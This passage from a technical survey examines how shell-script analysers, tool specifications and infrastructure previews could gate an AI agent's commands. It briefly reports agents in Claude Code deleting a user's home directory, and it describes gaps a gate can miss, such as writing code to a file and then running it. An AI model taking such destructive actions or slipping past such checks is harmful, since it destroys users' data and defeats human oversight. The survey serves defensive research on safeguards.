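3. The `&&` makes the next command depend on the result, so SaSh copies its state and follows two paths. On one, `cd` succeeds and `PWD` becomes d. On the other, `cd` fails.
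4. On the success path, `echo` prints the directory, so x = `PWD`. On the failure path nothing prints, so x is the empty text.
5. It reaches `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*` and applies the specification. The success path deletes everything in x, and the failure path deletes `/*`.
6. It checks the harm condition, which here is that the script deletes a critical path, such as `/home` or anything else directly under `/`.

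In the last step, SaSh uses a solver to decide whether to warn. Let P be the path condition, and let S be the statement that no deleted file path is critical. SaSh warns if P can be true but P and S can't be true together. On the failure path, P can be true because `$0` may well contain no slash. S is then always false because the script deletes `/*`, so SaSh warns. On the success path, P and S are both true if the script is in `/opt/steam`, so SaSh doesn't warn.

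In the terms of the previous section, harm is a must result on the failure path and a may result for the script as a whole. But harm is also possible on the success path. If somebody had put the updater in `/home`, it would delete every user's files. The verdict for that path is therefore "undecided", and SaSh doesn't report undecided paths. A command gate that approves only what it can prove harmless needs a different test, namely that P and *not* S can't both be true on any path. For many scripts, SaSh has nothing to report, but a sound gate still couldn't approve them.

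(The check for word splitting is stricter. SaSh warns if the range of field counts allows a dangerous split, even if the split might never happen.)

SaSh uses the same test to recognise a repair. If the developer puts the deletion inside `if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]`, x would have to be both empty and not empty for the failure path to reach `rm`. That is impossible, so SaSh discards the path and gives no warning.

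Lazarek and colleagues call this repair safe in every environment, but it fails if the script sits in the root directory and the user starts it from there as `./update.sh`. Then `${0%/*}` is `.`, `cd` succeeds, and `STEAMROOT` is `/`. Because that value isn't empty, the script again deletes every top-level directory. A sound analysis would have to return "undecided" unless its stated assumptions excluded this case, even though hardly anybody would install Steam there and a warning about it would annoy developers. The repair in the 2025 proposal covers this case by testing whether the path resolves to `/`.

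The real updater is 450 lines long and has 83 explicit branching points between the assignment and the deletion. If all were independent, there would be 2⁸³ paths, or about 10²⁵. SaSh therefore starts with a quick search that follows only the side of each branch with more commands that can destroy something. In `if [ -e $X ]; then rm $Y; else echo skip; fi`, it would follow the `rm` and ignore the `echo`. With a limit of five seconds, it finds the Steam bug in 4.8 seconds and prints "Deletion of /* due to empty $STEAMROOT". In a 518-line Debian installation script, the same strategy cuts the time to find a deletion of the current directory from more than an hour to 30 seconds.

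### Two methods and their ancestors

The forks, path conditions and solver are parts of symbolic execution. SaSh uses abstract interpretation to describe expanded text, replacing a set of possible texts with a simpler and usually larger set.

An abstract interpreter typically joins the results of two branches, but SaSh merges two states only if they agree on everything it models. For example, if the only difference is that one branch writes "1" to a file and the other writes "2", SaSh merges the states because it doesn't track file contents. Keeping other states separate avoids false alarms from impossible combinations such as "`DIR` empty, `OK` yes", but it leaves many more states to follow.

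*ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007) presented a much earlier analyser for bash scripts that relied on abstract interpretation throughout. It describes each piece of text by how many words it may become: none, one, or two or more. If an unquoted variable could become any number of words, attaching a fixed text such as `/var/tmp` to it gives "one, or two or more". ABash warns about this because a programmer who writes a variable and a path as a single piece almost certainly means one word. SaSh's field counts serve much the same purpose.

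ABash also covers loops of any length. It goes through the loop's body once to find which variables change, then analyses the body again, treating those variables as unknown. Mazurak and Zdancewic found bugs in 20 of 49 scripts from public software repositories. They also ran ABash on 60 start-up scripts from Ubuntu Linux, where it found no real bugs of this kind but raised false alarms on 11. They do not claim that the tool is sound, mainly because bash is so dynamic.

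SaSh's other ancestor is CoLiS, a French project that applied symbolic execution to the scripts that Debian Linux runs when it installs, updates or removes a package. These scripts run with full administrator rights, and *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* counts 28,814 of them. The project's tools found more than 150 violations of Debian's policy, and maintainers have fixed most of them. The tools found these violations with a very incomplete model of the shell. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) reports that the CoLiS interpreter passed only 8 of 161 tests of shell behaviour, mostly because it lacked common features such as `break`. An analyser can evidently find many real bugs while covering only part of the language. Partial coverage is riskier when the analyser is used to approve commands, because the harm may lie in the part it doesn't cover.

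### The optimistic assumptions

Almost every script can do damage on a machine with an unusual enough setup, so an analyser that reported all possible damage would flag nearly every script. SaSh avoids this by making several optimistic assumptions, each of which reduces false alarms or saves time but makes the analysis unsound.

**A command succeeds or fails as a whole.** In reality, `rm a b c` may delete any subset of the three files, which gives eight outcomes. SaSh considers at most two. It considers failure only where the script explicitly branches on the result, as with `&&` or `if`, and otherwise assumes success. This prevents a flood of warnings about full disks and missing permissions. But consider this sequence:

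```
mkdir "$D"
mv a.txt "$D"
mv b.txt "$D"
```

If `D` is a plain file, `mkdir` fails and the moves overwrite two files, as in the three-file loop. But under SaSh's rule, `mkdir` succeeds, so `D` is a directory and nothing is lost. SaSh can detect the Steam bug only because the script's author wrote `&&` after `cd`. When an author forgets that a command might fail, the script usually has no failure branch for SaSh to follow.

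**By default, SaSh follows a loop for at most three passes when it doesn't know the list of items.** It unrolls a loop over a known list completely. The limit keeps the analysis finite without the false alarms that widening can cause, but SaSh can miss harm that takes more passes to develop. For example, a script might start at `/data/a/b/c/d`, go up one level per pass until it finds a marker file or runs out of path, and then delete the contents of the directory it reached. If it finds no marker, the fifth pass leaves an empty path and the script deletes `/*`, but three passes only get as far as `/data/a`.

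If a script runs a command that SaSh has no specification for, such as `./cleanup`, SaSh assumes that the command has no effect. Narsipur explains that the only sound choice is to assume the program could do anything, but most real scripts contain such programs, and after the first one the analyser would know nothing about any file. His prototype assumes no effect by default, but has a switch that makes it discard everything it has learned about the file system instead.

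SaSh also makes smaller simplifications. It assumes an unknown word is something for the command to act on, not an option such as `-r`. It treats background commands as if they ran one after another, and it ignores code set up to run when the script receives a signal.

Surprisingly, the optimistic version finds more bugs, as this comparison on 116 documented bugs shows:

| Version of SaSh | Bugs found within 1 second | Most bugs found |
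| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic engine, not optimistic | 82 | 97 |
| Optimistic, without the search for risky branches | 98 | 111 |
| Full system | 97 | 115 |

The likely reason is that the basic engine spends its time on unlikely failures and never reaches the dangerous code. But it also lacks other optimisations, such as merging equivalent states, so optimism may not explain the whole difference. The comparison counts only bugs found. Lazarek and colleagues argue that optimism also reduces false alarms, which is very plausible, but they don't measure this.

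### What SaSh found

The 116 bugs come from 61 real programs that the researchers collected from sources such as GitHub, Stack Overflow and Debian's bug tracker. SaSh found 115 of them within 60 seconds each, and 97 within one second. The one it missed depends on what the developer intended. SaSh no longer warned about any of the bugs in the repaired versions.

ShellCheck produced a relevant warning for 42 of the 116 bugs, although the researchers counted any warning related to the problem, even if it didn't describe it. In 7 of those 42 cases, it still gave the same warning after the repair. The researchers then rewrote the programs containing the 42 bugs so that they looked different but behaved the same. In the Steam script, for example, they moved the slash from the `rm` line to the end of the assignment. ShellCheck found none of the rewritten bugs and SaSh found all 42. This shows how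 fragile text patterns are, but the researchers chose these variants to get past ShellCheck. ShellCheck's documentation says the tool is also meant to explain confusing syntax and point out pitfalls, so much of its value lies in advice that this test doesn't count.

SaSh's recall of 99% on this set probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. The researchers derived the eight kinds of misbehaviour that SaSh checks for by reviewing these same benchmarks. Two scripts also account for 30 of the 116 bugs. A MongoDB backup script whose developers used the wrong symbol for comments has 18, and a start-up file has 12 that come from an unset `PATH`.

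SaSh's search for new bugs is a better test of whether it generalises. In the weeks before submitting the paper, the researchers ran it on open-source projects and found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 of them, including PyTorch, Kubernetes and vLLM. The maintainers had already accepted 27 fixes. Some of the bugs could delete the wrong files, often because a path lacked quotes, but many only break a build or skip an error check.

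The evidence on false alarms is much thinner. The test on repaired programs counts a false alarm only if SaSh still warns about the repaired bug, so it would miss unrelated false warnings. For the 70 new bugs, the paper doesn't report how many warnings the researchers had to read to find them, so precision can't be calculated. They also ran SaSh on 119 scripts believed to be correct, which would have been ideal for measuring false alarms, but they report only running times. (SaSh finished 110 within a minute, and three didn't finish within an hour.) The number of false alarms on these scripts would probably be worth knowing, since ABash raised false alarms on 11 of 60 well-tested scripts.

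People wrote most of the 61 programs, but six are commands from reports about Claude Code. In two of them the agent deletes the user's home directory, and in another a failed `cd` leads to `rm -rf *`. SaSh found all eight bugs in these six cases. Each case is at most four lines long and took at most 0.12 seconds to analyse. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the commands because they had caused damage. Nobody has reported how often SaSh would interrupt an agent's ordinary work.

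### One command on one machine

A developer checking a script in advance wants to know whether it could go wrong on any user's machine, but a command gate only has to cover one machine, which it can inspect.

Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis (2021) explain in *Unix Shell Programming* that an analysis done in advance can either assume that the machine's state will stay the same, which is unsound, or assume the worst about everything that might change, which makes it nearly useless. They propose a system called Jash that inspects each command as it arrives, when the real values are available. Jash is meant to make scripts run faster, but the argument applies equally to safety. Narsipur's prototype already has a similar option to start from the machine's current state instead of an abstract one.

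For the steps in this section, the difference looks like this:

| Step | Script checked in advance | Command at the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of a variable | Any text | Read from the agent's shell |
| Does `cd` succeed? | Follow both paths | Look up the directory |
| What does `*` match? | At least one unknown word | List the files |
| `for f in *.txt` | Up to three passes | One pass per file |
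| Program without a specification | No effect, or any effect | No effect, or any effect |

Suppose an agent in Steam's folder proposes to run `update.sh`. The gate can determine that `$0` will be `update.sh`, so `${0%/*}` will be too. It looks up that path and finds a file, not a directory, so `cd` will fail. Unless something changes `STEAMROOT` in between, the script will delete `/*` if it reaches the deletion line. The gate can therefore make a definite prediction about this machine instead of a vague warning about some machines. If the agent proposes `/opt/steam/update.sh` instead, the gate finds a directory and can list the files that the script would delete.

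Expanding part of a command can itself change the machine, so the gate must limit what it expands during analysis. To find out what `rm -rf "$(./list-old-files)"` would delete, it would have to run `./list-old-files`, which might be harmful. Even `${D:=/tmp}` sets the variable `D` if it was empty. Greenberg and colleagues stress that a system like theirs must expand early only the parts that have no such side effects, which means anything else has to remain a symbol.

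Because the gate can inspect the real state, it also needs fewer optimistic assumptions. It can check whether `D` is a plain file instead of assuming that `mkdir` will work. If the check doesn't settle the outcome, the gate can often follow both possibilities, since agents' commands tend to be short. Five commands that may each succeed or fail give only 32 paths, compared with 10²⁵ for the full Steam updater. The gate could then return "undecided" in cases where SaSh would report nothing.

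The last row of the table is harder to improve. Agents constantly run builds, test suites and programs they have just written. `python fix.py` is a single shell command, and reading every file on the disk doesn't provide a specification for it. SaSh assumes by default that it does nothing. A developer using SaSh to find bugs might miss one as a result, but a gate that made the same assumption would approve a program that might delete anything the user owns.

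The 2025 proposal includes a partial answer for the case where the program is itself a shell script. Instead of piping a downloaded installer straight into the shell, a cautious user would write:

```
curl sw.com/up.sh | verify --no-RW ~/mine | sh
```

Here `verify` would analyse the installer and try to prove that it never reads or changes `~/mine`. Where the proof has gaps, `verify` would add a monitor that checks the script as it runs and stops it before it does either.

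## How does the analysis know what an external program will do?

The shell leaves most of the work to programs such as `rm`, `git` or `python`. These programs are written in many languages, and some come as compiled files without source code. Even an analyser that follows the shell's rules perfectly can't work out what these programs do, so it has to look up a command specification for each one or make an assumption about it.

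### A full specification for rm

What `rm` does to a path depends on its flags and on what the path names:

| The path names | `rm p` | `rm -r p` | `rm -f p` | `rm -rf p` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A file | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| A directory | Fails | Deletes it and its contents | Fails | Deletes it and its contents |
| Nothing | Fails | Fails | Succeeds, no change | Succeeds, no change |

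Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues point out in *Caruca* (2025) that every combination of flags may need its own entry, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of flags.

The table covers one path and assumes the user has the necessary permissions. A specification for `rm -r` with any number of paths needs four parts. Let T be everything at or below the named paths before the command runs, and let D be what the command deletes.

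| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Requires | Every named path exists, and the user has permission to delete everything in T |
| After success | D = T |
| After failure | D ⊆ T |
| Either way | Nothing outside T changes |

The loss of T is a must result if `rm` succeeds and only a may result if it fails, though a failed `rm` can still delete all of T. For example, `rm -r old missing` deletes all of `old` and then reports failure because `missing` doesn't exist. Under SaSh's simpler rule that a failed `rm` changes nothing, a gate would wrongly treat `old` as still there.

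The analysis depends on the last row, because without it the analyser would have to discard all its information about every other file whenever a command deleted one temporary file.

### Two defaults for unknown programs

If a program has no specification, the analyser can assume that nothing changes or that anything may change. Consider a session of ten commands in which `./prepare` and `./tidy` are unknown:

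```
mkdir out
ls
./prepare
ls out
mv a.txt out
mv b.txt out
./tidy
cat notes.txt
rm -r cache
wc notes.txt
```

If the harm condition is that the user loses the contents of a file they wrote, and `cache` holds only temporary files, the eight familiar commands are harmless unless an unknown program interferes.

If the analyser assumes that unknown programs change nothing, it flags nothing. If it assumes that they may change anything, it returns "undecided" for both of them. If it also has to judge all ten commands in advance, it returns "undecided" for three later ones, because `./prepare` might have replaced `out` with a plain file, in which case either `mv` could overwrite data, or moved the user's work into `cache`. (Taken literally, "anything" would include replacing `ls`, so this example assumes that unknown programs can't change the system's own commands.) A gate that judges each command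 just before it runs can check the disk again after `./prepare` finishes, which settles those three.

Counting "undecided" as a flag, each cell below gives the false alarms and then the misses:

| What really happens | Nothing changes, judged in advance | Nothing changes, looking again | Anything may change, judged in advance | Anything may change, looking again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No harm | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
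| `./tidy` deletes the user's photos | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| `./prepare` removes the empty folder `out` | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |

In the last row, `a.txt` is renamed to `out` and `b.txt` then overwrites it, as in the three-file loop. Checking the disk again catches this under either default, but it doesn't help with `./tidy`, because you can't tell from the state of the disk what an unknown program will do.

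If a thousand sessions include 2,000 runs of unknown programs, and one unknown program in a thousand is harmful, about two of those runs will be harmful. An analysis that assumes unknown programs change nothing will miss both. If it instead assumes they may change anything, it will flag both, but it will also flag every other unknown run, even if it re-examines the system before each command. Its precision on unknown programs is therefore 0.1%.

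Looking again also requires a pause between commands, and agents often leave none. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab*, split recorded agent commands into the programs they start. Claude's shell commands started 5.62 programs on average, compared with 1.53 for Codex, and 84.2% of Claude's started more than one. A gate that judges a long line as a whole has to do so before any of it runs, as in the "judged in advance" columns.

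The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, already has a cautious default for tools outside the shell. Developers can mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, an agent's software should assume that an unmarked tool is destructive and reaches external systems. But many developers leave their tools unmarked, and agents' software varies in how strictly it applies the default.

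A useful compromise is to assume that a program may change anything it has permission to change. If the operating system lets `./tidy` write only inside the project folder, the analyser's conclusions about the rest of the disk still hold after `./tidy` runs. The analyser can therefore rule out changes to the user's photos stored outside that folder, and nobody has to write a specification for `./tidy`.

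### Experts, manuals and test runs

The most direct way to get a specification is to have an expert write it, as SaSh's developers did for their small library. This is slow, and experts make mistakes. Lamprou and colleagues report that two graduate students spent 80 person-hours just recording which arguments 120 commands accept, and that their results had 16 discrepancies. The researchers also found errors in the handwritten specifications for PaSh, a system that speeds up scripts by running parts of them in parallel. One entry lists `grep` as always handling each line independently, which is wrong when the `-c` option makes it count matching lines.

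Their own system, Caruca, automates most of the work:

1. A language model reads the program's manual and lists its flags, its options and the type of each argument, such as a path or an integer. The model does nothing else.
2. Caruca generates test commands with up to four flags and pairs them with different starting states. A path may name a file, an empty directory, a directory with one item in it, or nothing.
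3. It runs each combination in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and records the system calls and the changes to files.
4. It turns the starting state into the "requires" part of the specification and the observed changes into the result.

For `rm` alone, this gives 8,749,056 combinations.

Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands. The exception was `git`, which needs a repository that Caruca doesn't create. Most of the handwritten specifications used for comparison describe whether a command can run in parallel, which doesn't help a gate. But 18 describe effects on files, and Caruca got all of those right.

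Lamprou and colleagues also estimate that Caruca's tests cover 97.78% of 666,468 command invocations found in scripts on GitHub. That figure is generous, because only about 10% of the invocations match a test exactly. Treating all paths of the same kind as equivalent, and all integers as equivalent, raises this to 18%. Most of the rest comes from treating any text argument as equivalent to any other, which is reasonable for `echo` but not for `xargs`, whose text arguments name another program to run. If text arguments are treated as equivalent only for commands that just print or filter text, coverage is about 35%.

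A deeper problem with using test runs in a gate is that they show outcomes that *can* happen, like the statements of incorrectness logic, while a gate needs a complete list. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of an imaginary `rm` that also writes a log file when it receives five paths. Caruca would miss the log file if it never tried five paths. It also doesn't vary environment variables or create symbolic links, and some of the accidents described earlier depended on a variable's value or a link's target.

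Caruca can also test one specific command with its real flags and arguments. This would suit a gate well, although such a test is close to a trial run.

### Why a tool's own description isn't enough

MCP tools come with a description of what they do, written for the language model. The analysis can't safely use this description as the specification, because the protocol doesn't check it against the code. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`, described as writing content to a file. Its code does that, but it also sends the size of the content to a metrics service.

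Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how common such mismatches are. They used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the matching code, and found inconsistencies in 9.93%. Their definition has two parts. A description is inconsistent if the tool's main function differs from the one described, or if

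actual effects ⊄ described effects

The second part restates the soundness condition for transfer functions, since a sound description has to cover everything the code can do. One of their examples is a tool that is described as searching local files by name but first opens the folder's permissions to every user.

The 9.93% figure overstates the danger to files, because the most common problem was a tool doing less than described, which wastes the agent's time but rarely destroys anything. The causes also include outdated documentation and careless wording, so trusting only well-meaning developers wouldn't solve the problem.

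MCP's markings have the same weakness, because a developer can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The standard therefore requires client programs to distrust markings from servers they don't already trust. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose making labels compulsory and allowing the value "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user. This would at least record what is unknown. They accept that labels from an open market would still need another basis for trust, such as certification.

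Formal rules derived from documentation still depend on that documentation. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract derived from its documentation. The system checks the contract's precondition before the call and checks the result against its postcondition afterwards. In tests on MCP-Universe, a set of tasks that use real MCP servers, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of calls. It stopped 17.6% before they ran, often because the agent had invented a value such as a file ID, and discarded the results of the other 11.8%.

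With GPT-5.2, the contracts raised the average success rate on these tasks from 37.6% to 57.0%. This is a large gain in completed tasks, but it doesn't measure whether the contracts prevented harm. The postcondition describes what a tool should return, so a tool that deletes a database passes if its reply is well formed. If the reply is malformed, ToolGate discards it, but this doesn't undo the deletion.

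ToolGate then tries another tool. In one example, it rejects a weather report because the humidity is missing and calls a second weather service, which is harmless. But if the first tool had sent a payment and returned an incomplete receipt, the same procedure could send the payment twice.

### Reading the tool's code

If the code is available, an analyser can derive the specification from it. Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in Rust. It follows the code from the tool's entry point, finds every library call that reads or writes files or uses the network, and produces a short summary, which they call a synopsis. For `write_file`, the synopsis records that the path can affect a file write and that the content can affect both a file write and a network message, which reveals that the tool sends metrics over the network.

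A synopsis lists everything that may happen, so it tends to be too broad. The agent supplies the file path later, so the analysis can't establish that a write stays inside the project folder. Adam and colleagues therefore ask developers to wrap each file or network operation in a small sandbox that checks the real path when the tool runs. The analyser verifies that every such operation goes through a wrapper and that the tool can't change the wrappers' settings.

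They tested the design on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

| Method | Harmful versions blocked | Harmless versions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed sandbox around all tools | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The prototype was tried on three scenarios chosen by its designers, which can show that the idea works but not how often it would fail. It also received the right policy for each scenario. The analysis becomes imprecise wherever a tool passes work to a shell command, a database or a web service. Many MCP servers are written in Python or JavaScript, where a sound analysis is much harder and would raise more false alarms.

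*ABSINT-AI*, the JavaScript analyser mentioned earlier, shows one way a language model could help with this. Its model chooses how to describe each object but can't alter the program state, so a bad choice can't make the analysis miss a bug. For example, an object called `config` may be worth tracking field by field, while a large lookup table may need only a rough summary. Language models are good at judging how much detail an object needs from its name and how it is used.

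Letting the model interact with the analysis worked 25% better than asking it directly for predictions. A 2025 workshop version of *ABSINT-AI* reported up to 70% fewer false alarms, and the later version reported up to 34% fewer, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup.

The same division of labour would make sense for commands. A model could choose whether to track a folder by its file count, its file names or their contents. Having the model write the specifications is riskier, because if it left out that `rm -r` deletes a directory's contents, the gate would approve harmful commands as certainly safe.

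### Programs that run other code

Interpreters such as `python` have no fixed effects to specify, because their effects depend on the code they run. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, Claude started Python about 21 times per 100 shell commands and Codex about 15 times. It is therefore realistic to assume two unknown programs in every ten commands, especially as these figures leave out other interpreters and build tools.

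The easiest programs to analyze are those that just pass a command on. `sudo` runs another command with administrator rights, so SaSh gives `sudo rm p` the same specification as `rm p`. The shell's `eval` runs a piece of text as a command, and SaSh can analyze it only if it can determine the whole text.

If the code is already on the disk, the gate can analyse it before it runs. Often the agent wrote the file earlier, so all of the code has already passed through the gate. To use it, the gate must keep track of file contents, which SaSh's file map doesn't do. Otherwise, the agent can write harmful code to a file and then run it, using two commands that each look harmless. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) describes such a write-and-execute chain among MCP tools. The study scanned 90,200 tools and reported 27,123 possible security problems. Sandbox tests confirmed 124 of a sample of 150. The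 study concludes that analysing tools one at a time isn't enough.

Package installers are harder to analyse because the code they run may not be on the machine before the gate allows or blocks the command. For example, `npm install` downloads JavaScript packages, which can include scripts that run during installation. The gate could add the option `--ignore-scripts`, which downloads the packages without running their scripts, and then analyse the scripts before allowing them to run. It would also need to ensure that the files it analysed are the ones that run, since a new version could appear in between.

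Build tools can create the code they run. `make` follows rules in a file, and one rule may generate a program that the next rule runs. The option `make -n` prints the planned commands, but it still executes lines marked to run in this mode, and it can't show what a program that doesn't exist yet will do. A sound analyser can therefore do little more than return "undecided" before the build starts, unless something else limits which files the build can change.

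## What do infrastructure previews show, and what do they leave unknown?

Infrastructure tools have a much better version of `make -n`. They can list the changes they would make to servers, databases and networks before making them. This is possible because the user describes what should exist instead of writing a series of steps, and the tool works out the steps by comparing that description with what exists now. The tools' developers have also already written many of the command specifications. For example, to make a tool manage a database properly, they have to specify which changes the cloud service can make in place and which require a new database.

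### How Terraform plans a change

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, manages infrastructure on many clouds. The user writes configuration files that list resources, such as a network or a database, and their attributes. A plug-in called a provider translates between these files and the requests that a particular cloud accepts. After each run, Terraform saves a state file that records the resources it manages.

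According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, `plan` first reads the current attributes of the recorded resources from the cloud. It then compares them with the configuration and proposes actions that would make the two match. Terraform can create a resource, update it in place, destroy it, or replace it by destroying it and creating a new one. The proposed changes happen only when someone runs `terraform apply`.

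Some values don't exist when Terraform produces the plan. If the configuration puts a new database in a new network, the cloud provider assigns the network's identifier only when it creates the network. The plan shows this identifier as `(known after apply)`, and Terraform also treats the database's reference to it as unknown. Terraform can still calculate with such values, returning "unknown" when it can't determine the result, much as Kleene's logic does.

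It can also keep partial facts about an unknown value. The protocol between Terraform and its providers allows these:

| Type of value | Partial fact | A question it can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | It isn't null | Will this setting have a value? |
| Text | Its first characters | Does the address start with `https`? |
| Number | Lower and upper bounds | Is the disk at least 100 GB? |
| List, set or map | Bounds on its length | Is the list empty? |

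These are abstract descriptions, like SaSh's prefixes and the ranges for file counts, so Terraform in effect contains a small abstract interpreter. OpenTofu, an open-source fork of Terraform, lets users supply such facts. For example, they can assert that an unknown string will start with certain characters, and OpenTofu raises an error if it doesn't.

Terraform also checks its predictions as it carries them out. According to its developer documentation, Terraform has the provider plan each change twice, once before the user approves the plan and again during the apply, when the missing values are available. Any value known in the first plan must stay the same in the second plan and in the final result, or Terraform reports an error. An unknown value can become any value of the right type. This resembles the soundness condition for transfer functions, with a check at run time instead of a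 proof. The guarantee is weaker because earlier changes may already have happened when the error appears, and because Terraform exempts providers built with its original development kit from some of these errors.

### One plan worked by hand

Suppose an agent wants to rename the network that an orders database uses. In this invented cloud, networks can't change their names, so Terraform has to replace the network. Identifiers start with the region, and the current network is `eu-4417`. A database can move to another network in the same region and keep its data, but a move to another region means replacing it with an empty one. The plan might contain:

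```
# example_network.main must be replaced
  ~ id         = "eu-4417" -> (known after apply)
  ~ name       = "shop" -> "store"   # forces replacement

# example_database.orders must be replaced
  ~ network_id = "eu-4417" -> (known after apply)   # forces replacement
```

The new name forces Terraform to replace the network, so the network's identifier becomes unknown. The database refers to that identifier, so its `network_id` becomes unknown too. Whether the database really needs replacing depends on the region in the new identifier:

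| Known about the new identifier | Does the database need replacing? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Yes for some identifiers, no for others | Undecided |
| It starts with `eu-` | No | Harm ruled out |
| It starts with `us-` | Yes | Harm in every possible state |

Renaming a network doesn't change its region, so the provider could attach the prefix `eu-` to the unknown identifier. If the provider's rule for databases then used that prefix, the plan would show a harmless in-place update.

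Without the prefix, the correct answer is "undecided", but Terraform has no action called "replace if necessary". A provider also can't switch from an update to a replacement between the plan and the apply. It therefore has to assume the worst and plan a replacement. Terraform then carries out that replacement, even if the new identifier turns out to start with `eu-`. In most analyses, a pessimistic assumption costs a false alarm, but here it can destroy a database that could have stayed. (Terraform's developers call it always safe to ignore partial facts about unknown values. That is true for the consistency of the plan, but not for this database.)

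A command gate should therefore classify applying this plan as "harm in every possible state" and block it. The agent can get a better plan by first creating the new network in a separate run. The network's identifier is then known, so a second plan can move the database there in place.

Planned in-place updates are less certain to happen. Spacelift's *Terraform Plan shows changes that are not applied* describes a plan that lists "4 to change" and an apply that then reports only one change, probably because values unknown during planning turned out to be the same as before. An update that depends only on an unknown value is therefore a "may" result, although the plan lists it alongside changes that are certain.

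### The previews in CloudFormation, Azure and Kubernetes

CloudFormation is the equivalent tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its preview, called a change set, marks `Replacement` as true, false or conditional for each modified resource. According to AWS's *ResourceChange*, the label is true if a changed property always requires a new resource and CloudFormation can determine the property's new value in advance. If it can't determine the value until the update runs, the label is conditional, whereas Terraform has to assume the resource will be replaced.

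If several properties change, the most severe change determines the label. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* includes an example that changes a server's tag, size and login key at once. A new tag never requires a new server, a new size sometimes does, and a new login key always does. The label is therefore "true", but it would be "conditional" without the new login key. The labels combine according to Kleene's table for "or".

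A conditional label can mean that the value doesn't exist yet, or only that nobody has checked the conditions. AWS's reference documentation lists the conditions for the server's size, so a gate could look them up and often determine whether the server would be replaced. The gate should also read a separate field that shows whether CloudFormation will delete the old resource, retain it or take a snapshot first, because replacing a database is much less harmful if the old one survives.

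Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* lists seven types of change that what-if, the preview tool for Microsoft's Azure cloud, can report. One is `Deploy`, which means that a resource's properties may or may not change. This explicit "undecided" result appears only in the shorter output format. The full format can instead report a change that won't happen. If a property's value comes from the `reference` function, what-if can't calculate it and always reports a change. What-if can also list default settings as deleted because the user's file doesn't mention them. Microsoft calls such errors noise. It had closed about 90 noise issues by an earlier stage of the tool's development, but its current documentation still warns about noise.

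Azure's what-if preview can miss changes too. It expands at most 500 nested templates and spends at most five minutes on them. Once it reaches a limit, it labels the remaining resources `Ignore`, the same label it uses for resources that the deployment won't touch. A gate that treats `Ignore` as harmless could therefore approve unexamined changes. In rare cases, what-if leaves out a module entirely because it can't resolve some of the module's details. Versions of the command-line tool before 2.75.0 did this without a warning.

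Even a correct preview is easy to misread. In Microsoft's example, a new version of a file removes one of a network's two subnets, and the summary reads "1 to modify". The deleted subnet appears only in the details, so a rule that checks for deleted resources would miss it.

Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, offers a server-side dry run, in which the real server processes the request but doesn't store the result. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the request goes through the usual checks, including plug-ins that can modify or reject it, and the server returns the object it would have stored. Some values, such as random names and assigned network addresses, will probably differ in the real run. If a plug-in has side effects and doesn't support dry runs, the request fails.

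A Kubernetes dry run tests the request realistically, but most of the consequences come later, when programs called controllers see the change in the stored objects and act on it, for example by starting or stopping containers. According to the documentation for Knative, a system that runs on top of Kubernetes, controllers don't act during a dry run and nothing contacts external systems. If an agent tries to delete a namespace, which groups related objects, the dry run can confirm that the server would accept the deletion, but it doesn't list the applications that controllers would then remove. To find those, the gate has to list the namespace's contents separately.

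For the question "will this delete an existing database?", the outputs translate roughly as follows:

| Tool | Output | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terraform | Destroy or replace | Must |
| Terraform | Update in place | Deletion ruled out, though new values may be unknown |
| CloudFormation | `Remove`, or replacement is true | Must, unless a policy retains the database |
| CloudFormation | Replacement is conditional, or the action is `Dynamic` | Undecided |
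| Azure | `Delete` | Must |
| Azure | `Ignore` after reaching a limit | Undecided |
| Kubernetes | The server accepts a dry-run deletion | Must for the named object, undecided for what controllers remove |

### What a preview takes on trust

All these readings depend on the preview starting from the right facts. Terraform relies on its state file for a record of which resources exist. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) points out that a cloud has no central view of its own state, only separate interfaces for each kind of resource. In the paper's example, somebody adds two virtual machines without using Terraform. Terraform refreshes only the resources it has recorded, so its next plan wouldn't mention the new machines, even if the plan changed the network they depend on.

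Refreshing can be incomplete even for recorded resources. Terraform's developers describe it as a best effort, because some attributes can be written but not read back and an old provider may not support a service's newer features. The option `-refresh=false` skips this step to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be wrong. A gate should therefore create the plan itself instead of accepting one from the agent.

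The machine's state can also change after the gate checks a plan and before the agent applies it. By default, `terraform apply` makes a new plan, which may differ from the one the gate checked. The gate can avoid much of this risk by saving the plan to a file and allowing the agent to apply only that file.

Permissions and quotas (limits on how much a customer can create) matter most when a change stops halfway. Terraform normally destroys an old resource before creating its replacement. If the account has reached its quota, Terraform may delete the old database and then fail to create the new one. AWS CloudFormation usually creates the replacement first, which reduces this risk.

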